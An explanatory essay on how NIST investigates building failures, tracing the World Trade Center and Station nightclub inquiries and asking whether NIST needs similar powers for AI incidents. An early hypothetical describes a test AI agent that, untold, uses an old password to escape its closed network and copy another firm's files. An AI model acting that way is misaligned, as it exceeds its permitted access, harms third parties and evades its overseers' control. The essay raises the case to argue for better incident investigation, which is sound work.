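# Investigating serious AI incidents from within a standards agency

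## How NIST investigates building disasters, and why AI raises the same question

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its scientists and engineers work on measurement, from atomic clocks to the strength of steel, and help industry agree on technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company, close a building or order anyone to follow a standard. But it has an unusual power to investigate when a building fails and people die. It may send a team that can enter the site, compel evidence and publish an account of why the building failed. Congress created that power in the National Construction Safety Team Act (the 2002 Act), which President Bush signed on 1 October 2002.

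NIST also houses the federal government's centre for testing AI, which now publishes advice on what companies should do when an AI system oversteps its limits. But NIST has no power to investigate afterwards why the system did so. It can cut up the columns of a fallen building to learn why it fell, but when an AI system fails it has to rely on whatever the company chooses to share. Whether Congress should change that depends a good deal on how well the building investigations have worked, and in particular on whether NIST's recommendations get adopted even though it cannot order anyone to follow them.

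### What a technical investigation is

A technical investigation examines how and why a failure happened. Its purpose is to prevent another failure, not to assign blame or damages. It is easy to confuse with the other work that follows a disaster.

Suppose a fire on the second floor of a hotel kills forty guests, most of them several floors up. Firefighters put out the fire and bring people down. This is incident response, and it ends when the danger has passed. The fire department then files a report stating that a fire took place, where, and how many people died. This is incident reporting, and authorities can have thousands of such reports without knowing why any of the fires killed people. Detectives investigate whether anyone committed a crime. The families' lawyers seek compensation, and must persuade a court that the owner or the builder breached a legal duty.

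The technical investigator wants to know how the smoke got from the second floor to the ninth, how many minutes the guests had, and whether a different door on the stairs would have saved them. She may well find that the owner, the architect and the builder all followed the building code and that the code was wrong. That finding is of little use in a prosecution, but it is about the most useful one she could give the people who write the code.

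Suppose a company is testing an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools) on a closed network. Without being told to leave the network, the agent finds an old password, gets onto the internet and copies files from another firm's server. Engineers respond by revoking the password and shutting the agent down. The company reports the incident to the other firm and perhaps to the government. Prosecutors may ask whether anyone broke a computer-crime law, and the other firm may sue for the cost of cleaning up.

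None of this explains why the agent left. Its instructions may have been ambiguous, its training may have rewarded finishing a task by any available means, or the monitoring software may have missed the first signs. Each explanation would need a different fix, and other companies running similar agents would want to know which one was right.

Federal guidance from October 2026 makes some of the same distinctions. Under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the agent's escape would count as a "control incident". (US federal documents since autumn 2026 write "super intelligence", or SI, where most other people write AI.) The guidance separates response from reporting, and it makes the analysis of evidence a voluntary part of response,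 done by the organisation that ran the agent.

### From the disaster to the report

NIST also studied structural failures before 2002. An older provision, still part of the U.S. Code, let it open an investigation on its own initiative after consulting local authorities, but gave it no right to enter a site and no power to demand documents. The 2002 Act added both. According to NIST's *What is the National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act?*, the Act was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The rules are now in the Act and in Part 270 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which NIST wrote to carry out the Act.

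Under the U.S. Code, NIST's Director may start an investigation by setting up a team after an event that makes a building fail and that either caused substantial loss of life or "posed significant potential" for it. NIST can therefore investigate an office block that collapses at night with nobody inside. Neither the statute nor the regulation puts a number on "substantial". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishment and Deployment of Teams* lists the factors to consider as the nature and impact of the event, how unusual or unforeseen it was, historical norms and "other pertinent factors". This gives the Director almost complete discretion.

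In other respects the regulation is narrower than the statute. The event must fall into one of these classes:

- a major failure in an earthquake, tornado or other extreme natural event;
- a fire that makes a building fail or spreads beyond it;
- a major failure well below the building's design limits, during construction or in active use;
- an act of terrorism, or another event that brings a presidential disaster declaration.

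The Director must also expect the investigation to produce significant new knowledge or recommendations for building codes. The Director considers whether a team would learn anything more if the technical cause is already obvious, whether a federal team would only repeat the work of equally good state or city investigators, and whether there is enough money and staff.

So a fire can kill many people and still get no team, if investigators would learn nothing new from it. When NIST wrote these rules in 2003, it expected to send out a team about once a year or less. It has done so much less often than that. By March 2026, the agency had completed three investigations and had two more under way, according to the updated version of NIST's *National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act* (2013).

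Once the Director decides to act, the team should set out within 48 hours of the event, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Director must also promptly announce the team in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigations*, NIST may make a first reconnaissance even sooner, within a few hours if possible. The Director can set up a team for this or just send people to gather information. Only a team has the right to enter property and subpoena evidence, so people sent without one need the cooperation of whoever controls the site.

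Every NIST team must include at least one NIST employee and outside experts, who may come from universities, private firms, professional societies or other parts of government. Under NIST's regulation, the team's leader, called the Lead Investigator, will be a NIST employee, and the Director should choose someone who can handle the press as well as the engineering. A narrow inquiry may need five people or fewer, and a broad one twenty or more. Outside members who do not already work for the federal government become its contractors, and their contracts must deal with conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are a real difficulty because the people who best understand a type of building have often designed some.

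The team's members can enter the site of the failure and any other property that holds pieces of the building. They must show credentials and a written notice of inspection authority from the Director. They may read design, construction and maintenance records during reasonable hours, test materials, and remove objects and records. They may not interfere unnecessarily with the owner's business. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Collection and Preservation of Evidence*, the Director can ask the Department of Justice to seek a warrant if the owner refuses entry.

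Under NIST's rules, the investigation team first invites people to volunteer documents and testimony. The Lead Investigator can then ask for specific items in writing, without the Director's approval, and can negotiate if the holder objects. The Director considers a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over evidence, only if that fails. Only the Director can sign a subpoena, and the Commerce Department's General Counsel must agree. Before signing, the Director weighs whether the investigation requires the evidence, whether NIST already has it, and whether the subpoena describes it specifically enough.

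The Director can go straight to a subpoena if the Lead Investigator shows in writing that someone may destroy evidence or that a witness may become unavailable.

A subpoena applies anywhere in the United States, but NIST cannot enforce it alone. If someone ignores it, the U.S. Code allows the Attorney General to bring a civil action in a federal district court. The person can be punished for contempt only if they then disobey the court. In the end, NIST's power to compel evidence depends on whether the Justice Department is willing to go to court.

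Nearly everything the team collects ends up at NIST. Team members from outside NIST must hand over original evidence as soon as practicable. NIST records where each item came from, documents its chain of custody (who has held it, and when) and stores it securely. These precautions matter because much of the later work involves re-examining the same objects. Investigators typically rebuild the event in computer models and run experiments, some at full scale, to check that the models match how real fires and beams behave. They may also change the design in the model to see whether different equipment or a different layout would have saved more lives.

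The team identifies what the Act calls the "likely technical cause or causes" of the failure, meaning the best-supported physical explanation, not a verdict on fault. NIST's regulation provides for a statement of the uncertainty in that explanation. The team must also assess the technical aspects of the evacuation and emergency response, so its work includes cases where a building stood long enough for everyone to leave but people remained inside.

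During an investigation, NIST must brief the public regularly and may hold public hearings to take testimony. It need not release the underlying records until the final report is out. After that, anyone can request them, subject to exceptions in the U.S. Code. NIST may withhold whatever the Freedom of Information Act exempts, and it must withhold anything whose release the Director judges might jeopardise public safety. It must also protect safety information that people volunteered and that is not directly related to the failure, if the Director finds that disclosure would discourage others from volunteering similar information.

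The team must publish its report within 90 days of completing the investigation, but the Act sets no limit on how long the investigation itself may take. In its rules, NIST anticipates that an investigation could take anywhere from a few months to a few years. Its past investigations have each taken at least two years.

The report must give the likely technical cause, any recommended changes to building codes, standards and practices or to evacuation and emergency procedures, and the research still needed. After publication, NIST must review the report, carry out or encourage the research, and promote the recommendations. Every February the Director must tell Congress how far others have implemented them. A standing advisory committee of up to twelve outside experts sends Congress its own assessment every January.

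### The limits on a team

Congress limited these powers in several ways. The statute seldom explains why, so some of the reasons have to be inferred from how the rules work.

A NIST team generally has priority over any other federal investigation and, since a 2022 amendment, over civil suits too. The exception is the NTSB, whose work comes first if it is conducting a related investigation. If an aircraft hit an apartment block, for example, both teams would want to examine the same wreckage, and one of them would need first claim to it. Congress gave that claim to the NTSB, the older body, whose powers it had just copied for the NIST teams. The NIST team keeps its authority and can continue its investigation, but it has to work around the NTSB's.

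The team also loses its priority to the law enforcement agency if the Attorney General, after consulting NIST's Director, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that a criminal act may have caused the failure. NIST's regulation goes further than the statute and also gives priority to state and local authorities, who only need to have opened a criminal investigation.

A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, with evidence that a defence lawyer will attack. An engineer who saws a bolt in half to look at the fracture may ruin that evidence. The team may still continue its own inquiry. It must help preserve evidence of the crime, and it will share what it finds, but NIST takes no part in the criminal investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General* provisions for these teams, it is not NIST's role to decide whether anyone committed a crime, broke a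 building code or bears the blame.

No part of a team's report may be used, as evidence or otherwise, in a suit for damages over any matter the report mentions. This rule dates from 1985, when it covered NIST's earlier kind of structural investigation, and Congress extended it to the new teams in 2002.

The provision includes no rationale, but its most likely purpose is to encourage candour. A contractor who expects a jury to see his statements in an official government report will consult a lawyer before he tells investigators anything. The bar also spares NIST's engineers from spending years defending their report in other people's lawsuits, and lets them publish a "likely" cause, with its uncertainties, without worrying that one side will present it as proof.

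The bar is also limited in scope. Its text covers the use of reports in suits for damages. It does not mention criminal trials, or the steel, drawings and witnesses, which remain available through ordinary legal means. NIST's regulation, however, extends the protection to information that outside participants create for the investigation, such as a consultant's calculations. Families who sue can still read the report and hire their own experts to establish the same facts, though hiring them is expensive.

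Finally, the Act does not give NIST authority to require anyone to adopt a building standard, code or practice. States and cities regulate buildings in the United States, and Congress did not change that. This limit may also help NIST's investigators be more impartial, because an agency that enforces a code has an interest in finding that the code was sound and that somebody disobeyed it.

This independence has limits, however. NIST says its research typically provides the technical basis for new codes and standards, and its staff are active in many of the organisations that write them. A team may therefore examine a rule that its own colleagues helped to draft.

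### How a recommendation becomes law

NIST cannot order changes, so it relies on a system it does not control to put its recommendations into effect. That system centers on model codes, which are building and fire codes that private standards bodies write and that have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. The International Code Council publishes the most widely used one, the International Building Code, in a new edition every three years. The National Fire Protection Association publishes another important set, including the Life Safety Code, which deals with getting people out of buildings safely.

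In the hotel example, suppose the team finds that smoke climbed the stairwell because guests had propped open the doors, and recommends doors that close automatically when an alarm sounds. Before a code body can vote on that recommendation, somebody from NIST or outside it has to turn it into a proposal. The proposal must give the exact words to add or strike out, the section they belong in, the reasons for the change, and an estimate of its effect on construction costs. Anyone may submit or oppose a proposal, and hotel owners and door manufacturers will probably both take part.

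At the International Code Council, a committee of building officials, designers and industry representatives hears the arguments and votes. The public then comments, and the Council's government members, mostly officials who enforce codes, make the final decision. At the National Fire Protection Association, technical committees vote on successive drafts. In both organizations, a proposal must persuade people who have no obligation to agree with NIST, and NIST's own regulation calls its recommendations "one of many factors" that these bodies consider. Model codes also rely for much of their engineering on separate technical standards, such as those for wind loads, so the committee for the standard may have to approve a recommendation about wind before the building code can adopt it.

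If the proposal survives, it appears in the next edition of the model code, but it has no legal force until a state legislature, state agency or city council adopts that edition. Many adopt it late, some amend it first, and a few skip editions. NIST's regulation bars the agency from any role in adoption. Even after adoption, a new building code applies mainly to new construction and major alterations, so an existing hotel may keep its old doors for decades.

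The investigation takes two years or more, the next edition of the code can be up to three years away, and states and cities then have to adopt it, so a recommendation that nobody opposes can easily take five years to reach a building inspector. One that costs developers money may take much longer, or may fail in committee however good the engineering behind it. A team's effect is therefore much better measured by how many of its recommendations ended up in a code, in what form, and where that code is law than by how many it made.

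### NIST's position in AI

NIST's AI centre began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce of several agencies to test AI models for national security risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST (NIST, 2025). Describing the approach at an awards ceremony that May, Lutnick had suggested that people wanted somewhere to ask whether anyone had checked a model, but said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

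On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which Reuters uses in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

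An "SI system" in a federal document from late 2026 is what the same office would have called an AI system that summer. The new term can mislead because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Some agencies have kept writing "AI". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being, as the lawyer Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*.

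The centre has worked with companies by consent under each of its names. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing what their systems can do in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons, assessing foreign systems, and helping industry write voluntary standards. This work gives its staff experience that an investigator would need. But finding out why something went wrong is a different task from testing a model beforehand, and a company's agreement to testing does not cover an investigation.

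None of those tasks gives the centre powers like those in the 2002 Act. No AI failure, however serious, requires or authorises it to open an inquiry. Its staff have no right to enter a data centre and read the logs, and NIST's Director cannot subpoena those logs. The Act's bar on using reports in damages suits covers only reports on structural failures. An AI company deciding whether to tell NIST how its agent escaped must therefore consider that a plaintiff could use the resulting report in court.

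NIST has begun to look at part of the problem. In May 2026 it held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report, says the work still to come includes monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of a system's developer, the business that deploys it and its users. Building investigators could take much of this for granted when they started, because a building has an owner, an address and, usually, a set of drawings.

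NIST could already compel evidence about an AI system in one narrow case. Its regulation counts fire protection, air handling and "building control" systems among the parts of a building that can fail. If an AI system ran the hotel's ventilation and sent smoke upstairs instead of outside, the event could meet the Act's test like any other fatal fire. A team could then demand the software's records from whoever held them, anywhere in the country, but it would have no authority to do so if the same system did comparable harm without a building failing.

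## The World Trade Center investigation, 2002 to 2008

The 2002 Act grew out of an investigation that went badly. On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center towers in New York, and both towers collapsed. No federal agency had the right to hold the wreckage while engineers worked out why they fell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief, and the American Society of Civil Engineers set up a study team of 23 people, most of them volunteers. FEMA gave the team $600,000, and the Society contributed about $500,000 in kind. The team did not work on the site together until 7 October, nearly four weeks after the attack.

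### The first study and the lost steel

By then contractors for New York City had spent weeks cutting up the wreckage and trucking it away, at first to reach possible survivors. According to the House Committee on Science's *Learning from 9/11* (2002), the record of a hearing that March, most of the steel from the towers' upper floors had left the site before the team arrived, and recyclers had melted it or shipped it abroad. Abolhassan Astaneh-Asl, a structural engineer at Berkeley with a small emergency grant, did his own inspections in the scrapyards because he could not get onto the site. The city refused to suspend its recycling contract, but the recycling plant eventually agreed to let engineers in and set pieces aside.

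The team lacked power over documents as well as steel. The towers' owners, designers and insurers feared lawsuits, and the team did not receive the engineering plans until 8 January 2002. FEMA also made the team's members sign confidentiality agreements, so other researchers could not tell whether they were repeating the team's work or leaving gaps in it. Sherwood Boehlert, the committee's chairman, complained of "excessive secrecy".

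Witnesses at the House Committee on Science hearing disagreed about how much the lost steel mattered. Glenn Corbett, who taught fire science at John Jay College in New York, called the FEMA study an assessment and not an investigation. He thought nobody could make a definitive statement about the cause without more steel from the floors the aircraft hit. Gene Corley, who led the FEMA team, replied that there was no sign that access to every piece would have made a significant difference. NIST's later work partly supported both views.

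Representative Anthony Weiner compared the response with the NTSB's, whose investigators had begun securing evidence almost immediately after an airliner crashed in New York that November. He promised a bill to give NIST similar powers. His colleague John Larson noted that the FEMA team would recommend subpoena power for some federal agency, but that neither FEMA nor NIST wanted it. The House Committee on Science took up the question again on 1 May, and Congress passed the Act that autumn.

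NIST had already announced its investigation on 21 August 2002, and it continued the work under the new Act. The Act's right to enter a disaster site came too late to help, because workers had finished clearing the World Trade Center site in May. But NIST could still use its new power to demand documents and testimony.

### How NIST reconstructed the collapses

Shyam Sunder, a NIST engineer, led the more than 200 people who worked on the investigation. Their main account is NIST's *Final Report on the Collapse of the World Trade Center Towers* (2005), which is based on 42 companion reports.

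The investigators had 236 pieces of steel, ranging from bolts to a section of outer wall three columns wide and three storeys high. Seven pieces came from a smaller neighbouring building. The rest made up 0.25 to 0.5 per cent of the steel in the two towers. None came from World Trade Center 7 (Building 7), a 47-storey office block that fell on the afternoon of the attacks.

This was enough to establish that the steel had been sound, and to that extent Corley was right. NIST had samples of every strength of steel specified for the towers. About 87 per cent of the column steel it tested exceeded the required minimum, and the rest was within normal variation.

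The sample could not show how hot the towers' steel had become. Metallurgists estimated past temperatures from cracks in the paint and from the metal's internal structure. They examined more than 170 areas on the outer columns and found only three columns that had passed 250 °C. No sample showed signs of reaching 600 °C, a temperature at which steel has lost much of its strength. But the columns they could examine made up only 3 per cent of the outer columns on the fire floors and 1 per cent of the core columns, so NIST did not generalise from them. Corbett's concern was justified on this point, because the surviving steel could neither confirm nor refute that fire had weakened the towers until they collapsed.

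NIST had to rely on photographs and video for much of the evidence that investigators normally get from wreckage. It collected nearly 7,000 photographs and nearly 7,000 video clips. It used the time stamps on four television recordings to fix the moment of the second impact at 9:02:59 a.m., then matched other images to that moment using smoke plumes, shadows and falling objects. This dated about 3,000 photographs and 2,700 clips to within three seconds. For each window in view, analysts recorded whether the glass was in place and how much flame or smoke was visible. They learned something about conditions inside from recorded phone calls and nearly 1,200 interviews with survivors and emergency workers.

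The investigators then simulated each tower's last hour or so in four linked steps, each supplying the starting conditions for the next:

1. **Impact.** A model of the aircraft, built from about 800,000 small elements, struck a model of the tower. The output was the broken columns, the spilled fuel and the places where flying debris would have knocked insulation off the steel. One run took about two weeks on a cluster of computers.
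2. **Fire.** A NIST program called the Fire Dynamics Simulator divided each floor into about 125,000 cells and calculated how the fire spread between them. The program could not predict when heat would break a window, so analysts removed each window when photographs first showed it missing.
3. **Heating.** Another program calculated how quickly the hot gases warmed each piece of steel, with or without its insulation.
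4. **Structural response.** The last model followed the damaged, heated frame as it expanded, sagged and shifted its load. The final run took 22 days for the north tower and 14 for the south.

NIST tested parts of this chain in the laboratory. It burned groups of three office workstations, some soaked in jet fuel or reduced to rubble, and made its predictions before lighting the fires. The simulator's predictions were within three minutes for the time by which half the energy was released, and within 10 per cent for the peak temperature rise near the ceiling. In separate tests on steel bars, columns and trusses, the heating program's average error was within 7 per cent for bare steel and 17 per cent for insulated steel.

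These tests could check the physics, but nobody knew the exact conditions, such as how fast each aircraft was flying or how much paper and furniture there was to burn. NIST identified the inputs that most affected the results and gave each a middle value and reasonable extremes. It combined these into a mild, a middle and a severe case for each tower. It dropped the mild cases because they did not match the visible impact damage. In the middle cases, the towers would probably have remained standing. The table compares the middle and severe cases for the north tower.

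| | Middle case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed | 443 mph | 472 mph |
| Angle of descent | 10.6° | 7.6° |
| Aircraft weight, relative to the middle estimate | 100% | 105% |
| How far aircraft metal stretches before breaking, relative to the middle estimate | 100% | 125% |
| How far tower steel stretches before breaking, relative to the middle estimate | 100% | 80% |
| Combustible contents of the offices | 4 lb per sq ft | 5 lb per sq ft |
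| Does the south wall bow inward? | No | Yes, roughly as in photographs |

Photographs taken at 10:23 a.m., five minutes before the north tower fell, show its south wall bowed inward by as much as 55 inches. Only the severe case reproduced this bowing, so NIST used that case for the full simulation, and did the same for the south tower. Where the results still differed from the photographs, analysts adjusted the inputs within limits they considered physically realistic.

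This method shows that impact and fire could have brought the towers down. It is weaker evidence for the exact sequence, because NIST chose the severe cases partly for their match with the bowing, so that match was not an independent test. Some of the severe values were also at the edge of what the evidence supported. For the south tower, the simulation used an aircraft speed of 570 mph, while NIST's estimate from video was 542 mph, plus or minus 24.

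Other checks were more independent. In the impact model for the south tower, debris piled up in the north-east corner of the 80th and 81st floors, where photographs showed it, and landing gear left the building through the correct corner. But an engine stopped inside the simulated tower, while the real engine had flown out the other side. The fire model never explained why one stretch of ten windows showed no fire. The heating step had the least support, because NIST had no photographs or other evidence from the towers to compare with the calculated steel temperatures.

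### What brought down the towers

Both towers survived the impacts. According to NIST, they would have remained standing if the aircraft had not stripped insulation from so much of the steel and started fires on several floors at once. Jet fuel lit the fires but burned off quickly, and office contents supplied most of the heat.

In the north tower, the fires weakened the core columns, which shortened and passed some of their load to the outer walls. Floors on the south side sagged and pulled the south wall inward until its columns buckled. The neighbouring columns could not carry the extra load, and the top of the building tilted south and came down 102 minutes after the impact. The south tower failed in much the same way along its east wall. It stood for only 56 minutes because the aircraft had done more damage to its core and the fires burned from the start where the insulation was missing.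 NIST judged that total collapse was inevitable once the upper section began to move, and did little modelling of what came after.

The missing insulation was central to this explanation. In one calculation, a large bare column in a furnace at 1,100 °C reached 600 °C in 13 minutes, while the same column with just over an inch of insulation had not reached that temperature after ten hours. NIST concluded that a similar fire without the aircraft damage would probably not have brought down either tower.

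The investigators also found that about 87 per cent of the roughly 17,400 people in the towers got out, including 99 per cent of those below the impact floors. In the north tower, the three stairwells stood close together, and the aircraft destroyed them all, trapping 1,355 people above. In the south tower, the stairwells were further apart at the point of impact, and one remained barely passable, allowing 18 people from above the impact zone to escape.

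The towers were at most half full that morning, and NIST found that the stairs were wide enough for the people present. NIST estimated that if each tower had held 20,000 people, a full evacuation would have taken more than three hours and about 14,000 people might have died.

NIST's investigation led to 30 recommendations, on subjects ranging from fire tests to firefighters' radios. NIST published them in draft in June 2005 and in final form that October, about three years after the investigation began. It had first expected to take about two years. Congress had provided about $16 million, though Corley had told the science committee that a comprehensive study would cost $40 million.

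### Building 7

NIST published its final report on Building 7 in November 2008, more than seven years after the collapse. No aircraft had hit the building, but debris from the north tower set it on fire. Fires on six of its lower floors burned out of control because the collapse of the towers had broken the water main that fed the sprinklers there. The building stood for almost seven hours before it collapsed.

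NIST concluded that heat had made the long steel beams under the floors expand. On the 13th floor, the beams pushed a main girder off its support at Column 79, near the building's north-east corner. That floor fell and brought down the floors below it as far as the fifth, leaving the column without sideways support over nine storeys. The column buckled, and the failure spread across the whole building. According to NIST, this was the first known case of fire causing a tall building to collapse completely.

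In some ways the Building 7 finding was more worrying for the people who write building codes than the findings on the towers. The towers fell after an attack had stripped their insulation. In Building 7 the insulation was largely in place, the fires were ordinary office fires, and the damage began at temperatures well below those at which steel loses most of its strength. Standard fire tests heat one column or section of floor at a time, so they can miss what happens when an expanding beam pushes on the rest of the frame. Of NIST's 13 recommendations, 12 repeated earlier ones. The new one was that designers should assess how thermal expansion affects a whole structure.

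NIST also had less evidence. It had no identified steel from the building to examine, so it relied on drawings, photographs, witnesses and computer models. The collapse began deep inside the building, out of view of any camera.

### From the recommendations to the building code

When the towers report came out, NIST's director, William Jeffrey, urged code bodies, states and cities to give its recommendations "immediate and serious consideration" (NIST, 2005). NIST also paid the National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit, to have code experts turn recommendations into proposals that committees could vote on. By October 2008, NIST had counted 23 resulting changes to the International Code Council's building and fire codes. Three of those in the 2009 International Building Code can be traced fairly directly to the investigation.

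The first concerns how firmly sprayed insulation sticks to steel. NIST had estimated that the impacts shook the towers with about 100 times the force of gravity, enough to loosen some insulation that no debris had touched. It recommended performance requirements and inspections for insulation in service. The older code accepted a bond strength of 150 pounds per square foot, while the 2009 edition required 430 in high-rise buildings and 1,000 in those taller than 420 feet. A stronger bond should also help in ordinary buildings, where vibration or careless maintenance can loosen insulation long before any fire.

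The new model code also required luminous strips along the stairs of most new high-rises, so that people could find their way if the lights failed. The Port Authority, which owned the towers, had added similar markings after a bombing in 1993, and some survivors of the 2001 attacks said the markings had helped. New York City began requiring them in its high-rise offices in 2004, before the model code did.

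Lastly, new buildings taller than 420 feet, other than apartment blocks, needed one more stairway than before. This was the change that property owners fought. In 2008 the General Services Administration, which manages the federal government's offices, joined the Building Owners and Managers Association in trying to have it removed. They argued that the stairway would cost too much to build and take up too much rentable space for protection against a very rare event. So one federal agency was trying to repeal a rule that came out of another's investigation. The Council's voting members kept the rule.

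The requirement for an extra stairway came with an exemption, however, for owners who install elevators designed for evacuation in a fire. There is a reasonable case for this, since elevators helped many people leave the south tower before the second aircraft struck. But that impact disabled the elevators, and the only way down from above it was a stairway. The owners also had a point about the evidence, because NIST itself had found that stairway capacity was not a significant factor that day. The case for more stairs depended on NIST's estimate of what would have happened in a full building.

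These changes are binding only where a state or city has adopted them, but they show that NIST's recommendations could survive organised opposition. This took some help from outside code experts and about four years of work after the report.

### The criticisms

The House Committee on Science reviewed the towers report in October 2005, in a hearing published as *The Investigation of the World Trade Center Collapse* (2005). Some of the harshest critics were people who had wanted NIST to have more power. Corbett, by then a member of NIST's advisory committee, said NIST had run a research project and waited for information to arrive. Sally Regenhard, whose firefighter son died in the attack and who led the families' Skyscraper Safety Campaign, objected to vague language and a reluctance to investigate aggressively. James Quintiere, a fire engineer at the University of Maryland who had once headed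 a fire research division at NIST, said in a statement to the committee that government lawyers had discouraged fact-finding.

All three were unhappy that NIST had not made full use of its legal powers. It never issued a subpoena in this investigation. NIST replied that it had obtained what it needed through cooperation, and the possibility of a subpoena may have encouraged people to cooperate. Many of the gaps that NIST acknowledged could not have been filled by a subpoena, such as those left by Port Authority records that the collapse destroyed. But NIST also lacked floor plans for most of the offices of one large tenant in the south tower, and because it never compelled anyone to hand over records, it could not be sure what else had been kept back.

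To secure voluntary cooperation, NIST accepted a substantial part of its evidence under nondisclosure agreements, so outside engineers could not check it. Families who had complained about FEMA's secrecy made the same complaint about NIST. NIST did hold 19 public meetings and briefings before the final report and invite comments on the drafts, but according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *World Trade Centre disaster study yields 30 recommendations*, the public had six weeks to comment on some 10,000 pages.

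NIST said the Building 7 report took so long because it had set that work aside so that the same staff could finish investigating the towers. This is plausible given its budget. The delay meant that the 2009 code was nearly complete when the report appeared, and that for years NIST had no official explanation to counter the rumours about the building.

Critics also said that many recommendations were too general for a code committee to enact. NIST had deliberately left out specific thresholds because it held that choosing an acceptable level of safety was a matter of public policy. The bodies that write codes and standards therefore had to set the thresholds and defend them. Parts of the building industry had different complaints. Schulte (2003), a fire protection columnist, asked whether experts were using the collapse to extract research money from the government. Dowling, in *United States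 can learn from worldwide fire engineering expertise*, thought NIST was reluctant to learn from other countries' experience of designing buildings around calculated fires.

Quintiere raised the most substantial technical objection. He suspected that the insulation on the floor trusses had been too thin from the beginning, so that fire could have brought the floors down even where the insulation was still in place. NIST had found no test or calculation to support the original thickness. If he was right, the lesson for other buildings would be quite different.

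NIST had a testing laboratory build four floor sections like those in the towers and heat them in a furnace. All four carried their full design load for about two hours without collapsing, including one with only half an inch of insulation. NIST also calculated that the fires burned out in any one place after about 20 minutes. It concluded that the thickness of the insulation contributed to the collapses but was not the governing factor.

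That is good evidence against Quintiere's explanation, but it is not conclusive. The longest test floor was 35 feet, because no furnace could hold the towers' 60-foot spans. With the same insulation, the 35-foot floor received a lower fire rating than a 17-foot one, so NIST itself questioned whether results from short floors apply to long ones.

NIST found no evidence to support claims that explosives brought down the towers. Video shows both collapses starting at the floors where the aircraft hit and the fires burned, and the walls had been bending inward for minutes beforehand. For Building 7, about which similar claims were made, NIST calculated that even the smallest charge able to cut the critical column would have been deafening half a mile away, but no recording contains such a sound and no witness reported one.

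Supporters of the theory point out that part of Building 7 was in free fall for a little over two seconds. NIST's draft report had not acknowledged this, and a physics teacher challenged the draft. The final report confirmed the free fall and attributed it to the outer columns buckling over about eight storeys, after the inside of the building had failed. That explanation fits the video, which shows a rooftop structure sinking several seconds before the outer walls moved.

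NIST made its case harder to check when it withheld some of the Building 7 computer files. Ronald Brookman, a structural engineer, had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2009 NIST's director invoked the 2002 Act's public-safety exception, and the agency refused to give Brookman 3,370 files, including details of how the models represented connections between beams and columns. NIST was concerned that a tested model of how a tall building collapses could help someone bring down another one.

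The risk may be real, but outsiders cannot assess it without seeing the files. NIST released many of the building's drawings, so another engineer can build a separate model. But if the two models give different answers, she cannot compare them connection by connection to find out which is wrong. This is a serious limitation for Building 7, because the explanation depends on how one girder came off its support, and the steel that might have shown this was never recovered.

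## The Station nightclub fire, 2003

On the night of 20 February 2003, between 440 and 458 people were inside The Station, a small wooden nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. The rock band Great White opened its set with fireworks, and the sparks lit polyurethane soundproofing foam on the walls around the stage. The fire killed 100 people.

NIST set up a team a week after the fire. The 2002 Act was less than five months old, and this was the first new disaster for which NIST used it. Unlike at the World Trade Center, the ruins were still there when NIST got its powers, but Rhode Island's criminal investigation took priority.

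A cameraman from WPRI, a local television station, was filming inside the club. *Report of the Technical Investigation of The Station Nightclub Fire* (Grosshandler, Bryner and colleagues, 2005) used his tape to time the fire to within about two seconds. The first people in the crowd recognised the danger 24 seconds after the foam caught fire. The band stopped playing at 30 seconds, and the fire alarm sounded at 41. For the first minute or so, people left in an orderly way. By 90 seconds, thick black smoke was pouring from the windows, and 12 seconds later the tape shows people piled on top of each other in the front doorway.

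More than half the crowd headed for the front entrance, which had double doors on the outside but only a single door inside them. The fire soon made the door beside the stage impassable. The other exits were a side door in the bar and a door in the kitchen, which customers might not have known about. About a third of the survivors whose routes are known climbed out through windows. The first fire engine arrived less than five minutes after the first emergency call, but it was already too late to save the building. Overcrowding was not the main problem, since the 2003 model codes would have allowed about 420 people in a similar club.

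### Investigating alongside a criminal case

In its *NCST Technical Investigation Plan*, NIST expected to examine physical evidence and use the medical examiner's reports. Grosshandler and colleagues got no physical evidence from the scene and did not obtain the reports. The criminal and civil cases also prevented them from interviewing many witnesses.

The most important thing NIST's investigators lacked was a sample of the foam. The day after the fire, other investigators found a roll of similar foam in the club's basement and gave it to the police. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms (ATF) burned samples at the state's request. NIST had the results of those tests but could not get a sample to analyse, so it never established whether the foam contained a fire retardant.

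Burning a foam sample destroys it, and other people wanted the same roll. People suing over the fire also had to ask a judge for foam to test, according to the court decision *Albert L. Gray, et al v. Michael Derderian, et al* (Justia, 2005). Claims Journal's *Judge Says Criminal Trial in Deadly Nightclub Fire Case Still a Year* (2005) reported that the criminal trial was at least a year away, partly because the court had not settled how much foam anyone could test. Lawyers for the victims had their own collection of 717 items from the ruins, according to Eyewitness News' *Civil attorney views evidence collected from nightclub fire*.

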